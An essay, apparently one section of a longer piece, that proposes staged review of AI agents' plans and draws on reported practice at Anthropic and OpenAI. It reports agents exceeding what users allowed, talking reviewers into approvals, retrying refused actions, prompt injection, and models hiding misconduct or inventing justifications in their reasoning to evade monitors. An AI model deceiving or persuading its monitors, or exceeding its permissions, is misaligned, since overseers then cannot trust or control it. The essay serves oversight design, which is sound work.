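These ratings put facts before predictions and predictions before arguments, however the criteria are weighted. The criteria conflict on whether the proposer's name, in the last row, should come before the arguments, because the name is a plain fact and an argument is not. Filtering by relevance first resolves this, as it did for which side hired a forensic examiner, because the reviewer can see whether a plan loses bookings without knowing who wrote it.

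Whoever decides which plans get a staged review can still use a good track record as evidence. A specific doubt should be treated differently from a general confidence score. If the proposer writes that it never checked whether the archive is complete, that belongs with the facts, because the reviewer needs to know it.

A proposer could present its arguments as facts, so the case manager needs a rule for separating the two. A statement would count as a fact only if the reviewer can check it, for example by opening the log of Tuesday's restore. A prediction would have to include a specific result and when someone will check for it. The case manager would hold back anything else, such as "the old copy is redundant", until the arguments are disclosed.

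### The five stages

1. The reviewer reads the task and its limits, and writes down what any acceptable plan must achieve.
2. She reads the plan and records a verdict, her confidence in each objection, and the failures she thinks most likely.
3. She reads and checks the facts and predictions, then returns to the plan with any questions they raise.
4. She reads the arguments for approval.
5. She gives a final verdict, under rules that limit how she can change the first one.

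Suppose the hospital wants its appointment records on a new server by Monday. Patients can book online at any hour, and the hospital must not lose any bookings. Staff must also be able to restore the records as they stood on any of the last 90 days.

The reviewer turns this into three criteria. Every booking made before the switch must reach the new server, the last 90 days must stay restorable, and staff must be able to return to the old system if the new one fails. Like the DNA analyst's rules for inclusion, these are harder to loosen once she has written them down. They describe results and leave the method open, so she is not drafting a rival plan.

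She then sees the plan:

| Step | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday, 8 pm | Delete the 90 nightly backups on disk B to make room |
| 2 | Saturday, 6 am | Copy all records to the new server and compare the totals |
| 3 | Sunday, noon | Switch the booking software to the new server |
| 4 | Sunday, 10 pm | Delete the old database |

She rejects the plan for two reasons. The first is that step 1 seems to break the 90-day rule, though she marks this as tentative because other copies may exist. The second, which she marks as certain, is that bookings patients make between Saturday morning and Sunday noon go only into the old database, no step copies them across, and step 4 deletes them. She lists the most likely failure as a fault that staff discover on Monday, when they have no old system to return to.

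She then opens the archive's file list and the log of Tuesday's restore, finds all 90 backups, and withdraws the first objection, citing both. The prediction that the totals will match is probably right, but it doesn't answer the second objection, because the comparison happens before patients make the bookings that will go missing. She checks the plan again for a later copy and finds none.

The proposer's arguments are that a trial run finished without errors and that every extra day with two live copies is a security risk. The reviewer has already noted 30 hours of lost bookings, so she looks for an answer to that and finds none. If she had read the arguments together with the plan, she could easily have taken the clean trial and matching totals as proof that the move loses nothing.

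The arguments still help her, because they explain why the proposer is in a hurry to delete the old database. She approves the plan on the condition that the proposer copies the weekend's bookings across after the switch and disconnects the old server from the network for a week before deleting anything. Disconnecting the server also deals with most of the security risk.

### Rules for changing the verdict

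The reviewer could withdraw her tentative objection on her own because she could name a fact that answered it. To withdraw the objection she was certain of, she would need a fresh reviewer to agree, much as Dror and colleagues suggested for confident findings under LSU. The fresh reviewer would read the task, the plan, and the facts and predictions, but not the arguments or the first verdict. If the two reviewers disagreed, the person who set the task would read both sets of reasons and decide.

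An argument alone should never cancel an objection to an irreversible step. This rule guards against giving way to an AI's explanation, as the doctors and the people choosing meals tended to do in the timing experiments. The veterinary radiologists had the opposite tendency and mostly left their first answers unchanged, which is why reviewers must also check the facts and go back to the plan.

LSU limits changes in both directions, but here it seems better to limit only the change from rejection to approval. A reviewer who has approved the plan and then finds that the archive is empty should be free to reject it at once. This makes sense when delay does little harm and a mistake is permanent. For a plan to stop a cyberattack already under way, delay may be the greater danger, and the first reviewer should be able to reverse a rejection on their own.

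### Staging every plan or only some

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs approval only for actions that reach outside a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed review and 7 were refused. These were single actions rather than plans, but the proportion is a useful starting point for an estimate.

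Suppose an organisation reviews 10,000 plans a year, and ordinary review would wrongly approve 100 seriously flawed ones. Staging takes an extra six minutes per plan and catches a fifth of the flawed plans it covers. It also leads reviewers to reject 1 per cent of the sound plans it covers, and each of these rejections takes up two hours. A filter picks out 720 plans as risky or ambiguous, including 90 of the 100 flawed ones. All of these figures except the 720 are invented.

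| | Stage every plan | Stage the 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review time | 1,000 hours | 72 hours |
| Sound plans rejected | 99 | about 6 |
| Time lost to those rejections | 198 hours | 13 hours |
| Flawed plans caught | 20 | 18 |
| Hours per flawed plan caught | 60 | 5 |

Staging the other 9,280 plans takes about 1,100 more hours and catches two more flawed ones, at roughly 560 hours each. That would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw did a great deal of harm. But if the filter's 720 plans included only half of the flawed ones, staging the rest would catch ten more at about 110 hours each. The filter should therefore select any plan with a step that is irreversible or affects other people's data, and any plan whose steps are hard to interpret.

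The table also depends on reviewers staying equally alert, which people do not do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a session in which one permission request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. They refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but staging the review of every plan could well tire reviewers before they reach the risky ones.

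Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections may just mean that the user wanted something else. Still, people seem more willing to question a whole plan than one command among dozens, which suggests that a reviewer's attention is more useful on plans.

People may also stop using a check that is too burdensome. In an account of its automated code reviewer, OpenAI warns that users will bypass a slow or noisy system, and reports that it chose to catch somewhat fewer problems in order to raise fewer false alarms.

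### Reviewers already denied the proposer's reasoning

Claude Code can send its requests for approval to a second model, a classifier, instead of to the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. The software removes all of the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to "talk the classifier into making a bad call". Sequential unmasking has a similar purpose, although a detective who mentions a confession isn't usually trying to persuade the examiner.

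Anthropic removes the results of earlier commands for another reason: to protect the reviewer from prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. Because the reviewer doesn't see the results, it cannot follow instructions planted in them.

Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the command results. This made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user allowed, but the company does not say by how much. Because Anthropic added both together, it is unclear which one caused the decline. A reviewer that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so a reviewer needs to see the task even if it never sees the agent's reasons.

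The reviewer works in two steps, which makes it possible to measure how reconsidering changes its decisions. A quick filter blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. The model then reasoned at length about the actions the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The test had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate after both steps could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent.

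The model saw the same material both times, apart from a final instruction. Nobody gave it a rationale, but its own reasoning still led it to approve some dangerous actions along with the harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Written acceptance criteria address that mistake more directly than masking does.

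By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the reviewer more facts before an action ran, including any unsaved changes a command could discard and whether an upload's destination was public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked the system and recommended improvements. Anthropic responded mainly by supplying this kind of context, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These facts are a good model for the third stage of the proposed procedure because they come from the user's system, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's account.

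The reviewer for Codex sees more of the agent's own words. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the agent's commands and their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, and the page does not explain why. The agent can still argue for its actions in the visible updates.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task, and so to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

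OpenAI has a different motive for hiding reasoning during training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for such training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

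The purpose of hiding a model's reasoning from the grader is to stop the model from learning to evade monitors that read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. Forensic masking has a different purpose, which is to keep information from biasing the examiner. Because OpenAI's mask protects the reasoning rather than its reader, OpenAI has no objection to other models reading it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that effective monitoring depends on detecting unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning as well as its actions.

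Even software can disclose what it was meant to withhold. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, though it saw no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward system, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected three models before anyone noticed. A hospital that relies on software to withhold a rationale should check the log of what the reviewer actually received.

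Each of these systems either withholds the reasoning permanently or shows it from the start. None of the developers describes revealing it after a first verdict.

### Where the comparison fails

A proposer writes both the plan and the reasons for it, whereas a suspect cannot redesign a fingerprint to suit the examiner. If the reviewer reads the plan before the reasons, the plan itself can be worded to persuade her. Step 1 might say "remove redundant backups", so she reads that the backups are unnecessary before she has checked. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a developer trains a proposer on how often reviewers approve its plans, wording that wins approval will become more common.

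The case manager can strip such wording and leave "delete 90 files from disk B". Anthropic does something similar by removing the agent's descriptions of its commands. Its reviewer also has to judge what a command would do, so an agent cannot hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking script. Stripping persuasive wording is harder with a plan to reorganise a hospital ward, which may consist entirely of prose. The choice of steps can also persuade a reviewer. Comparing the totals in step 2 looks like a safeguard against lost bookings but isn't one, and a filter for loaded words would not remove it.

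The proposer may even write the task. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, and Anthropic notes that everything the second agent does then looks authorised. The hospital should therefore send its requirements directly to the reviewer.

A rejected proposer can also try again. Anthropic's software stops an agent after three refusals in a row. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time, though real attempts are not independent. A second attempt is often a real improvement, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. But the reviewer of a revised plan should see the earlier versions and the objections to them, or a proposer could keep rewording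 the same plan until someone approves it.

Hiding the rationale achieves less when the reviewer can work it out. A model trained like the proposer may read "delete the old database on Sunday" and infer the security risk of keeping it. But it cannot reconstruct the log of Tuesday's restore, so it would have the arguments without the facts, the opposite of what the procedure intends. A developer could measure how much the reviewer can infer by asking it to guess the proposer's reasons before seeing them and counting the correct guesses.

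Reviewers of this kind are already in use. The blog post *AI to AI code reviews* (2026) notes that the Codex reviewer comes from the same model family as the agent it checks. It also cites data suggesting that a company's reviewing tool leaves fewer comments on code from the company's own agent than another company's tool would. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because comment counts do not show how many problems the reviewer missed.

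If the reviewer's verdict is final, double counting is not a concern, and the only reason to stage disclosure is that her judgement is imperfect. But a hospital manager might read her approval alongside the proposer's claim that the trial run was clean. If she approved because of the trial run, the manager counts it twice. Her record should therefore state which facts and arguments the verdict relied on.

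Plans are in one respect easier to study than fingerprints, because the hospital will know within days whether bookings have gone missing, while a laboratory seldom learns who really left a mark. The hospital can then score the initial verdicts, the final verdicts and the proposer's predictions against what happened. These scores cover only the plans that went ahead, so the hospital would also have to try some rejected plans on a test copy of its records to find out how many good plans its reviewers turned down.

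### Blind and informed copies

A human reviewer has to see the material in order because they cannot unread a rationale. With a model reviewer, a developer can instead make several copies and give each one different material at the same time. One copy would get the task and the plan, a second would also get the facts and predictions, and a third would get all of this plus the arguments.

In the hospital case, the first copy might object to both deletions and the second only to the loss of bookings. If the third then approved the plan, the arguments alone would account for the approval, and a person should look at the plan. If a copy objected only after reading the arguments, the proposer's arguments would have revealed a problem that the plan did not show. Reluctance to reverse a first verdict cannot distort the comparison, because no copy has to change its mind.

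Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single disagreement may be noise. If 3 of 10 blind copies and 9 of 10 informed copies approve the plan, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. Approval by all 20 copies, however, is much weaker evidence than 20 separate opinions, because copies of one model share its blind spots. The additional runs need not take much more computation. Anthropic's two-step reviewer reuses nearly all the computation from its first step, and copies that start from the same task and plan could do the same.

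The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a comparison of this kind. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules of a simulated security exercise. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought.

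Investigating every record that either version flagged would have missed at most 19 per cent of the violations, though probably with more false alarms. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the reviewer got worse. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. To find out whether shared blind spots were the cause, testers would need to repeat the comparison with a reviewer from another company.

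### When to show everything, or nothing

The case for fully informed review is strongest when the reviewer's verdict is final and the reasoning was not written to win approval. *CoT Monitoring* describes an early test at OpenAI in which a model that read an agent's chain of thought was much better at detecting cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. An agent working out how to cheat may say so in its chain of thought but is unlikely to say so in a rationale addressed to the reviewer.

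AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reading both a model's actions and its reasoning as typical practice, but warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The reasoning can also be incomplete or false. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints planted in test questions but mentioned them in only 25 per cent of those cases. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

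These results are compatible with AISI's 51 per cent, because a chain of thought may reveal one agent's misconduct but lead reviewers to excuse another's. A hospital could give the chain of thought to a separate monitor that looks only for signs of deception, and withhold it from whoever judges the plan.

An informed reviewer can also ask questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning as it answers can improve detection further. If the hospital's reviewer asked how the weekend's bookings reach the new server, the proposer might itself notice the gap. A staged procedure can also allow such questions, as long as she asks them after recording her first verdict.

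Fully blind review is a better choice when a refusal does little harm and the agent's reasons could hardly affect the decision. If an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an unknown website, no explanation should make a reviewer approve it. When a command is wrongly blocked in Claude Code, the agent usually needs only one retry, so Anthropic can accept some false alarms to have a reviewer that the agent can't persuade.

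Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of blind review. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a blind reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Similarly, if the hospital's reviewer could never see where the proposer got the name "disk B", she would have to block the deletion or risk erasing the wrong disk.
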